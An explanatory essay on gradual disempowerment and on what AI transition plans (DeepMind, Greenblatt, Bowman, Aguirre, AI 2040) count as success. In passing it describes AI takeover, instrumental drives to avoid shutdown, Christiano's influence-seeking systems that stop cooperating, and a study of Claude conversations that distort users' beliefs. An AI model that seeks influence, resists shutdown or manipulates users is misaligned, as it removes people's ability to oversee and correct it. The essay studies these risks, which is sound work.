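# Gradual disempowerment and how AI transition plans define success

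## Transition plans and the possibility of losing influence without a takeover

A transition plan is a published proposal for how AI developers or governments should get from today's AI to superintelligence without a catastrophe. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including military ones. A plan's success criterion is the condition that must hold, by the plan's own account, for the plan to have worked. In most plans, the criterion is broadly that no AI system seizes power and nobody uses AI to cause mass harm.

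Gradual disempowerment is a failure that could happen even if both of those conditions were met. It is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. No one seizes power, and the AI systems may all be doing what their operators want.

### Takeover and misuse

The first transition plans responded to two older worries. One is takeover, in which AI systems seize control against the will of the people they exist to serve. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this idea from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave it a systematic form. Bostrom's argument rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a very capable system need not have good aims. According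 to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people, without malice, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. A plan writer who takes that even half seriously will address it before anything else.

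The other worry is that people will misuse AI to cause severe harm deliberately, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Work to prevent AI takeover can make misuse easier, since a system that reliably obeys its operator will also obey a malicious one. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think researchers could in principle find methods that do not.

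In most of this work, alignment means single-single alignment, in which one AI system reliably does what one person or operator wants. The vocabulary comes from Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which sorts research problems by how many people hand over a task and how many AI systems receive it, from "single/single" up to "multi/multi". Critch and Krueger already asked whether studying the single/single case was adequate, and they listed "human enfeeblement" among the risks.

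Much AI safety work is still organised around takeover and misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and develops technical defences for the first two. A slow loss of influence would fit best under structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many actors. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a similar pattern in leading AI companies' tests of their models, which typically look for abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. Chin treats gradual loss of control as a separate catastrophic risk that people increasingly regard as credible but that is not usually a basis for testing. This omission is partly understandable.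 An evaluator can ask a model for help with a pathogen and grade the answer, but testing models one at a time would not reveal a society's declining influence over its own institutions, because that is not a property of any one model.

### Losing influence by small steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the current form of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025. They hold that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because those institutions cannot run without people. If AI becomes more competitive than people in almost every role, from labour and decision making to art and companionship, managers and officials will come under pressure to use it, and those who refuse will eventually be replaced by those who use it. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them, and a loss in one area makes losses elsewhere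 harder to resist. This process does not require AI systems to coordinate with each other. Eventually, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be permanent and could plausibly lead to extinction, a much worse result than a world in which people stay well off but have less influence.

A hypothetical town of nine thousand residents has a food-packing plant, a council and a weekly newspaper. When a supermarket finds a cheaper supplier, the plant's manager replaces the packing line with AI-run machines, and later the bookkeepers too, to keep the plant from closing. The council is short of money and has an AI system decide planning applications. Decisions that took the clerks six weeks now take an afternoon, which pleases residents who want to build. The newspaper lets its only reporter go and has an AI write up every public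 meeting from the recording, so readers get more local news than before. All three systems do exactly what their operators ask, so the town has single-single alignment throughout.

Ten years later the plant applies to take more water from the river, and many residents object. Their parents could have threatened to strike, but the plant no longer has a local workforce. The council once relied on taxes from local wage earners and now gets most of its revenue from the plant. The newspaper's AI accurately summarises a meeting at which the plant's AI presented the figures, but a human reporter might also have heard from a farmer that the wells were running low. Residents still vote, but the councillors they elect grant the licence because the town's budget depends on the plant.

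Nobody in this story broke a rule or wished the town harm, and each decision was defensible at the time. If the council had kept its clerks, it would have issued permits more slowly than the next town, and the plant could have expanded there instead.

Residents of a real town, though, could appeal to a national government or move away, and plenty of towns have lived through the loss of a main employer without anyone calling it an existential risk. For the town's trouble to become humanity's, the same substitutions would have to happen at about the same time in the national government and in the places people might move to. Most of the dispute over gradual disempowerment is about whether this far larger claim is true. The town example shows only that the obedience of each AI system does not by itself guarantee that the people living among them keep their influence.

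### How the idea developed

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known early account of a slow failure, which he called "going out with a whimper". He thought catastrophe would probably not take the stereotyped form, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its creators by surprise. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that are easy to measure over short periods. For example, a system can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants. In Christiano's scenario, institutions hand more of their work to such systems, and measurable proxies displace the things people care about. Companies pursuing profit end up mostly manipulating their customers, and police forces create a false sense of security by suppressing complaints and hiding their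 failures. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems while voters become less able to perceive those problems. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the essay's second half, AI systems that seek influence for themselves gain it quietly and then, during a war or some other shock, stop cooperating. Christiano says both halves describe what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, if developers cannot build AI that tries to do what its operators want. This condition matters more for the later debate than the second half does, because a plan that solved intent alignment could fairly claim to have answered Christiano. One reader objected in the comments that even the slow half was less peaceful than it sounded, because AI systems chasing badly chosen goals would end up in control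 of military force that people could not overcome. On that reading, the slow half also describes a takeover, though a more gradual one.

Kasirzadeh's paper, which first appeared in January 2024, contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which AI causes an abrupt large-scale catastrophe, with a slower "accumulative" one. Kasirzadeh attributes the dominance of the decisive picture partly to the definitions people were using. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, takes a true existential catastrophe to be by nature a single decisive moment, which leaves little room for a sum of smaller harms. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI-driven manipulation, disinformation, surveillance and job losses weaken the systems a society depends on until a fairly modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next. This account still ends with a triggering event and a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues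 describe a process that requires neither, in which institutions could go on growing and functioning but have less and less reason to serve people.

The name was also in use before their paper. On 1 February 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published Eisenpress's page *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (2024), which asked whether an AI takeover could happen gradually. Later press coverage credits Kulveit's group with coining "gradual disempowerment", but it is fairer to say that they turned an existing phrase into an argument with stated premises.

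Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger (who also helped introduce the single/single vocabulary) and David Duvenaud wrote the January 2025 paper. In July 2025 a version appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic venues, with its thesis in the title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A position paper argues for a view and need not report experiments. Its acceptance suggests that reviewers found the case worth debating, but leaves open how likely the outcome is. The lay summary on ICML's page for the paper is blunter than the abstract, and concludes that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient".

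Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at the AI company Anthropic. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud gave a 70 to 80% probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, and argued that forces acting on whole civilisations could take control away from people even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. The figure is a personal judgement, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out such odds.

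Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, divides the problem into two phases in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a response to the paper. Failing the first phase means losing outright. People who get through it still face the second, in which they must keep effective control of the future alongside AI that is more capable than they are in essentially every domain, by a widening margin. The alternative is to accept the loss of control and try to make it turn out well, which Mowshowitz considers possible but very hard, especially if the loss was unintended.

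The idea reached a general audience in the autumn of 2026. On 19 October, CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, by the reporter Shaun Raviv, which presented gradual disempowerment as possibly the hardest AI catastrophe to stop and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that evaluates the role of robots in workplaces, told CBS that it ranked first among Chooi's personal concerns, and that many people feel powerless because any solution would require effort from the whole of society. The next day, the website Futurism published *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026), much of which is about individuals who let a chatbot do their thinking, such as students who hand over their homework. Habits like these may well make gradual disempowerment easier, but Kulveit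 and colleagues attribute it mainly to competition that rewards institutions for replacing people. That competition would operate even if everyone thought for themselves.

### Where AI stands, and what remains to settle

As of December 2026, nobody has released a superintelligence as defined above, but the kind of substitution the argument starts from is under way. Programmers have AI write their code, and Meta, Google and OpenAI offer assistants that act on a user's behalf. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios in September that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

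Anyone writing or judging a transition plan faces two questions. The first is whether plans do leave out gradual disempowerment and, if so, whether they are right to. If aligned AI would help people notice and correct the problem, or if property and votes would protect people even when their labour was no longer needed, little is lost when a plan concentrates on takeover and misuse. If not, a plan could meet its own success criterion and still leave people unable to affect what happens to them. The second question is whether a plan could do anything about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it, and the pressure they describe falls on every firm and government at once, including those that have not agreed to any plan.

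## What it means for people to be disempowered

Writers on AI use "disempowerment" for anything from relying too heavily on a chatbot to the end of human civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues warn of people losing the ability to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, but leave open how much influence people must lose, over what, and whether they could get it back. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework that would define gradual disempowerment clearly. The definition matters for transition plans because any plan that lets AI do useful work would fail under a loose one, while a very strict one would apply only once it was too late to act.

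### Power over people and power to do things

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise have done. Power to do things is the capacity to act, and Bales is most interested in the capacity to build a good life, which includes finding food and shelter and forming friendships.

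Gaining power to do things, unlike gaining power over people, need not come at anyone's expense. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer and grows rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. So even if AI systems become very powerful, it does not follow that people become less powerful. Bales thinks the simplest argument for human disempowerment rests on this mistake, because it infers from AI's growing power to do things a conclusion that would follow only from power over people. The argument needs another premise, for example that AI systems acquire land or energy that people need.

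Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others. "Incapacitation" is people's loss of the capacity to build good lives, and "disenfranchisement" is the loss of humanity's influence, as a whole, over the decisions that shape civilisation.

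These losses can occur separately. AI-run companies that bought up most farmland could incapacitate people without giving anyone an order. Bales also imagines humanity keeping the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People on Earth would be free and comfortable but would have no say in most of what happened. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because that depends partly on how bad it would be.

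Bales wrote about AI systems that seize power, and set aside cases in which many systems with modest goals together cause a loss that none of them aimed at. Gradual disempowerment is such a case, and the closest of Bales's three terms is disenfranchisement. The residents of the town with the food-packing plant lost their say over the river, although they kept their homes and no machine gave them orders.

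### How much people lose, and for how long

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than ever, while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people control 90% of an economy that produces 100 units of goods a year, which gives them 90 units. Some decades later the economy produces 10,000 units and people control 5% of it, which gives them 500 units. They are more than five times richer, even though their share has fallen from 90% to 5%.

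Political disempowerment might also look like success. Crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, so a change of government has less and less effect. In the absolute case, people can no longer secure basic needs or affect what happens to them. Food or housing becomes unaffordable in an economy that is rich by standard measures, or citizens live under laws they cannot understand without AI.

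A shrinking share can lead to absolute disempowerment even when incomes are rising. People with 500 units can buy far more clothes and entertainment than their grandparents could, since AI makes these cheap. But the supply of land is fixed, and its price depends on what the owners of the other 95% will pay. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition for land, energy and raw materials to be one route to absolute disempowerment. How harmful a shrinking share is depends on how many necessities are scarce in this way.

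Neither term says how long the condition lasts. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, deal with that separately. Theirs is a failure-mode analysis, meaning that they trace what would have to go wrong, and which safeguards would have to fail, before each kind of catastrophe could happen. They write people's effective influence at time *t* as *H*(*t*), a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A second quantity, *Q*, is the probability that people will keep their influence or regain it, given that some hazardous process is under way:

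*Q* = P(no permanent loss of influence | the hazardous process)

A country under military occupation has an *H* near zero, but its *Q* may be high if its exiled government is intact and its allies are winning the war. A peaceful and prosperous country could have a high *H* and a low *Q* if its citizens still get most of what they ask for this year, but the officials who knew how to run things without AI have retired and nobody is training replacements.

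Sienicki and Sienicki don't say how to measure *H* or how influence should be spread among people, so their notation frames the problem but doesn't solve it. They also warn that a low *Q* is only a forecast. Anyone who claims that people have permanently lost their influence must explain why no realistic way of restoring it remains. They don't count delegation alone as disempowerment. People need not supervise every action as long as they can revise objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but they can lose that ability while keeping formal authority.

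Permanent disempowerment is therefore compatible with material comfort, and a population could be in absolute disempowerment for a decade and then recover. Some later writers obscure this distinction by making permanence part of the definition. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), for instance, defines gradual disempowerment as a "permanent loss of human agency" through institutional mechanisms. Under that definition, nobody could identify a case until it was irreversible, which makes the term useless as a warning. It is better to ask separately how far the loss has gone and whether people can still reverse it.

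### Outcomes that resemble gradual disempowerment

Several other outcomes leave people with less power, and disputes about gradual disempowerment often turn out to be about one of them.

| Outcome | Who ends up deciding | Whether anyone intended it | Whether people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI systems, against people's will | Yes, the AI systems | Probably not, because those systems would resist |
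| Power concentration | A few people | Usually, though market forces can also produce it | Sometimes, but less easily once AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders |
| Unemployment | Voters, owners and officials, much as before | Seldom | Often, and governments can replace lost income |
| Voluntary handoff | AI systems, with people's agreement | Yes, the people who agreed | Only if they keep a working way to take decisions back |
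| Gradual disempowerment | AI-run institutions, often with people nominally in charge | No | At first, but less easily as people lose leverage and skills |

The table's entry on intention for gradual disempowerment agrees with Chin, who classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many actors. But it is not the only outcome in the table that can be unintended. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his critical notes on the 2025 paper, Tom Davidson observes that power could also become concentrated in a few hands without a coup, if elites let competition and cultural change run their course. Davidson thinks this is more likely than everyone losing power. The two outcomes differ in who ends up in charge.

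Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose control without an AI system or anything else gaining it. A food supply run by many AI systems, for example, could become too disrupted or too complicated for anyone to control.

People most easily confuse gradual disempowerment with unemployment, because the loss of work is one of its causes. But losing work is not enough by itself to disempower people. Pensioners do not work, and politicians in many democracies court them eagerly. Nobody has seen a country in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position and the state does not need anyone's labour.

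### Four hard cases

A rich rentier, someone who lives on income from property and investments, moves to a country where foreigners can't vote. By Kulveit and colleagues' wording, the rentier is not disempowered, because a person with a large fortune commands resources. In Bales's terms, the rentier has ample power to build a good life but is also subject to a state that could take the fortune away. Jan Kulveit made a similar point about living on capital in a reply to Davidson in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he said that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. A single rentier who dislikes the government can leave, but if all of humanity lived on dividends from an AI-run economy and had no influence over the institutions that protected those dividends, there would be nowhere to go. A definition of disempowerment should therefore cover how secure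 people's resources are as well as how large.

A king reduced to a figurehead has the opposite problem, because he keeps his titles but loses most of his influence. Kulveit's example, from the same exchange, is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors go back to about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The agency is still named for the monarch, who now has little influence over it. Measuring disempowerment by legal authority alone would miss this loss.

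The comparison is weaker as history. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. This is closer to a takeover followed by some prudent concessions. Chin and colleagues also stress that control is always relative to who is in control and at what level, and the power kings lost went to Parliament and eventually to voters. An example supports the claim about humanity only if the lost power does not pass to other people.

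Kulveit and colleagues themselves give the example of a minority culture that flourishes on the margins. They observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with better tools for making art, wider reach through digital media and stronger ties between tribes, yet are marginal within modern states. They suggest that human culture might be in a similar position beside a much larger machine culture. The example shows that a culture can flourish creatively without having much influence. We can learn little from it about how people would lose influence, since Indigenous peoples lost their position through conquest and dispossession rather than by falling behind in a competition that nobody directed. It is also less clear here than in the other cases whether a similar future would be bad. Kulveit and colleagues concede that relative disempowerment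 in culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to correct a harmful drift once it began.

The hardest case is a ward, a person whose affairs a trustee manages, when the trustee is wise and honest. The ward gets better results than they would have got alone. One recent attempt to measure the effect of an AI adviser, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), starts from a subtraction:

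disempowerment = what the person could have achieved without the adviser − what the person can expect to achieve with it

Both amounts are valued by the preferences the person had at the start, so an adviser cannot improve the score by persuading people to want less. The ward's score is negative, which on this index means the trustee has empowered them. But the paper also tracks what people could secure while ignoring the adviser's messages. Under its assumptions, this amount falls as the adviser's influence grows, leaving the person with "goals intact and hands tied". The ward can therefore lose by this second measure even while gaining on the index.

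Philosophers disagree about which measure matters. As Bales reports, Philip Pettit holds that a person who could interfere with you at will dominates you even if they never do it, and Robert Sparrow argues on similar grounds that people should avoid being at the mercy of even a friendly AI. On one view Allen discusses, power exercised for someone's benefit does not dominate them, so a good trustee is no more objectionable than a good coach. In many countries, a court can remove a trustee who behaves badly. A ward with access to such a court depends less on the trustee's character than a ward without it, even if both have the same excellent trustee and the court never has to act.

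### Whether handing over decisions can increase control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson challenges the 2025 paper most directly by objecting that it treats handing decisions to AI as a loss from the outset. Davidson argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could do better on all these counts. It could also handle problems that human officials could not, which Davidson thinks "could increase our effective control of the situation". Refusing to hand over decisions might then be a grave mistake. Davidson would also find it reasonable for an AI-run government to come to regard human decision making as an inefficiency or a security risk, much as adults do not let a ten-year-old make big decisions.

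Chin and colleagues' definition of control supports this objection. They define control as the ability to set goals and achieve them, so a person who achieves more of their goals by delegating has more control. They compare someone who commands things but cannot get what they need to a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook. Insisting that people make every decision themselves could leave humanity in the farmer's position, formally in charge but unable to get what it wants.

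The other half of Chin and colleagues' definition addresses this. Whoever is in control must be able to change goals as well as set them, and they list the inability to change goals among the ways of losing control. Suppose a coastal city gives an AI system the job of keeping its streets dry. For twenty years the system does this better than the city's engineers ever did, and the residents gain control over floods. Then they decide to let part of the shore return to marsh. If the council can change the instruction, the residents still have more control than they did before the handoff. But the council may be unable to change it because the engineers have gone, the pumps and the port depend on one another in ways nobody on the council understands, and the insurers will not cover a manual shutdown. The residents are then bound by a choice their parents made, even though the system has followed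 its instruction throughout.

Sienicki and Sienicki, who start from risk, reach much the same view. They would not call an arrangement disempowering as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives and institutions that can revise it. This answers Davidson without rejecting the main point, because they accept handoffs that people can undo in practice.

The reply has a drawback, however, because people sometimes gain by limiting their own power, as when a government makes its central bank independent so that ministers cannot print money before an election. Two rival states might want an AI system to enforce a treaty because neither could switch it off. And if people are as unreliable as Davidson says, they may also take decisions back foolishly. An irreversible handoff could be a free and even a sensible choice. But it would be the last choice of its kind, and whoever made it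 would have to be right about the AI system and about everything later generations might want.

Davidson could add that a truly aligned AI would give decisions back on request. That may be right, but Kulveit replied in the comments by asking whom government AI systems would be aligned to. A system that served the state as an institution might have no particular reason to return decisions to citizens who wanted them back.

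### What conversations with AI show so far

Most of this is theory, since nobody has watched a society hand over its institutions to AI. The closest large body of data concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) reports on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the 2025 paper, and the other two are at Anthropic.

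They study situational disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into a view about jobs and nature that is not really theirs, or write a public comment for them that does not reflect their views. Losing a skill does not count by itself. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is no more disempowered on this definition. Deferring to someone does not count either, unless it leads to one of the three distortions.

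A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They took conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and used a small Claude model to screen out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

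| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that family members and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, or a user might leave nearly every decision to it. Users usually asked for this, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted the answer with little resistance. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate, with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of them, compared with less than 1% in software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

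They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written and they had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice don't always return to say so.

The severity figures are rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations that showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential or a related warning sign, such as emotional dependence on the assistant.

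To measure changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Users also approved of conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when someone had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did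 not know it was false.

None of this is yet evidence that humanity is losing influence over its institutions. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same people would have got worse advice elsewhere. It also looks at conversations one at a time, so it would miss a person who regrets a message one day and ignores the assistant the next. More fundamentally, situational and gradual disempowerment are different conditions, and either can occur without the other. A resident of the packing-plant town who understands the water figures, knows what they value and votes accordingly is fully empowered in the situational sense, although the vote changes nothing. Conversely, someone with wildly false beliefs about their neighbours may live in a country whose government still answers to its citizens.

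Sharma and colleagues also make this distinction, and describe the 2025 scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive. They suggest the two could be linked, because people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work does not reflect their human members' values, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people want. Testing that would mean following organisations over several years to see whether the people in them can still change a decision after AI has taken over the work behind it.

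## What published plans count as success

Critics say an AI transition plan could succeed by its own standard while people lose their say over what happens to them. Whether this is fair depends on what each plan counts as success, which risks it leaves out, and what it assumes people will be able to decide once AI systems reliably do what their operators want. The last of these matters because gradual disempowerment could start at that point, where many plans stop.

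Some published plans mention gradual disempowerment, or the wider class of risks it belongs to, but state that they address something else. Others never mention it. A few include part of an answer, and the most detailed of these, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is the hardest to fault for leaving the problem out.

### Explicit exclusion

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is a plan by Google DeepMind researchers to prevent harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. It explicitly excludes structural risks. To prevent misuse, a developer identifies a model's dangerous abilities and uses security, access limits and monitoring to keep them from malicious users. To address misalignment, the developer trains the model to have acceptable aims and monitors it in case the training fails. The developer can then make a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to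 use.

All of these defences act on a model or its user. The town's food-packing plant, council and newspaper could each have produced an excellent safety case. Monitoring would have found nothing, because no user had bad intentions and no system had aims of its own. DeepMind's plan could therefore have succeeded on its own terms, and the same thing could still have happened to the town. The researchers never claimed that success would rule this out.

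Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, limits *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) to the risk named in its title. It compares what safety-minded people could do at different levels of political will. Under Plan A, governments want to reduce the danger enough to make a strong international agreement and slow AI development. Political will declines with each later plan until, in a fifth case, Plan E, hardly anyone with power is trying to reduce the danger. Greenblatt scores these cases by the chance of an AI takeover, which he estimates at 7% for Plan A and 75% for Plan E.

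A government can use such a score to estimate roughly how much safety it could gain by cooperating. But the score doesn't distinguish between two futures without a takeover, one in which citizens can still overrule an AI-run ministry and one in which elections no longer change anything. Both would fall within the 93% of cases in which Greenblatt's Plan A works.

### Silence

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* in September 2024, a few months before Kulveit and colleagues released their paper. *The Checklist* is now mostly of historical interest, but it is directly relevant here because, according to its subtitle, it describes what succeeding at AI safety will involve.

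Bowman divides the future into three stages. In the first, the lab prepares. In the second, AI can do any job that a person can do remotely, including AI research, and the lab uses it to speed up safety work. Before this stage ends, the lab must have completely solved the core problems of alignment, or achieved something nearly as hard that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. Bowman's example is corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. In the third stage, models are broadly superhuman, and Bowman expects governments and other large organisations to be so involved that the lab has few major decisions left to make on its own.

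This is a reasonable account of when a safety team has finished its job, but it stops before describing where humanity ends up. One complaint in a 2025 forum debate about gradual disempowerment was that Bowman had written almost nothing about power and the state, although Bowman expects many of the big decisions to move to the state. An earlier reader had asked for a clear description of the situation at the end of the plan and an argument that it would be acceptable. But that reader preferred to build AI systems that outperform the best experts and deserve enough trust that people can defer to them on hard questions without checking the answers. The argument was mainly about how trustworthy the systems would have to be and how long to wait before building stronger ones.

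Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far more restrictive plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which Bensinger and colleagues wrote *The Problem*. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could go ahead safely. The dangers they name are human extinction from misaligned superintelligence, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious people, but they do not include a slow loss of human influence.

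The halt might still do a good deal to prevent gradual disempowerment, because firms and ministries will keep needing people as long as AI cannot replace them in almost every role. But Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI applications that are safe by their standards, and these can change a society too. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2040*, thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox. A bigger uncertainty is what happens when the halt ends. Governments could resume development once they were satisfied about the risks of extinction, instability and misuse, and the competition to replace people could then intensify.

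Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a milder slowdown and opposes a general pause. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that political institutions move very slowly while AI advances very quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined laws for the leading labs, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

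These measures all act on labs and their models. They would give institutions some time, and a government that keeps up with events is better placed to notice its citizens losing influence. But a government can be quick without being responsive to its citizens. The council in the packing-plant town became much quicker, and residents still lost influence.

### Refusing to build a replacement for people

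In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues that developers should not build full artificial general intelligence (AGI), let alone superintelligence. He defines full AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, wide generality and strong intelligence. A system with one or two of these properties can be a powerful tool that leaves a person in charge, but a system with all three can take the person's place. Under his plan, governments would enforce this limit by capping the computing power that developers may use and making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

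Aguirre's success criterion is therefore partly that people keep their influence. They keep it because nobody builds AI that could replace them, and development goes into tools that help people with what they already do. The plan aims to make the first premise of the gradual disempowerment argument false. None of the other plans discussed so far sets out to do this, although Scher and colleagues' halt would have a similar effect while it lasted.

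Aguirre's line wouldn't prevent every case. It would probably have permitted all three AI systems in the packing-plant town, since each did a single job. Excellent tools may also let five accountants do the work of five hundred, and the other 495 would lose their place in the firm even though every system in it is still a tool. Some people would still make the decisions, so the result would be closer to power concentration than to gradual disempowerment. The protection also lasts only as long as governments can enforce the line, because it depends on a certain kind of system not existing.

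### *AI 2040*: a plan that continues after alignment

The fullest transition plan to date is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published on 9 July 2026. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race to build smarter-than-human AI would end in extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is their recommendation for avoiding both. Its six authors include Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen.

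Unlike plans that treat alignment as sufficient for success, Plan A is unusually direct about what could go wrong afterward. According to Plan A, even if the companies manage to align their AI, a tiny group or a single person would for some months control "the world's only army of superintelligences". Some of the options those systems put forward would amount to taking over the world. In that scenario someone gains power, whereas in gradual disempowerment people can lose power without anyone else gaining it.

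In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), though he was giving a personal view. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies have to make their AI research public, so dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The governments then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, stopping in the mid-2030s when systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems work under guard on alignment and almost every other problem. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

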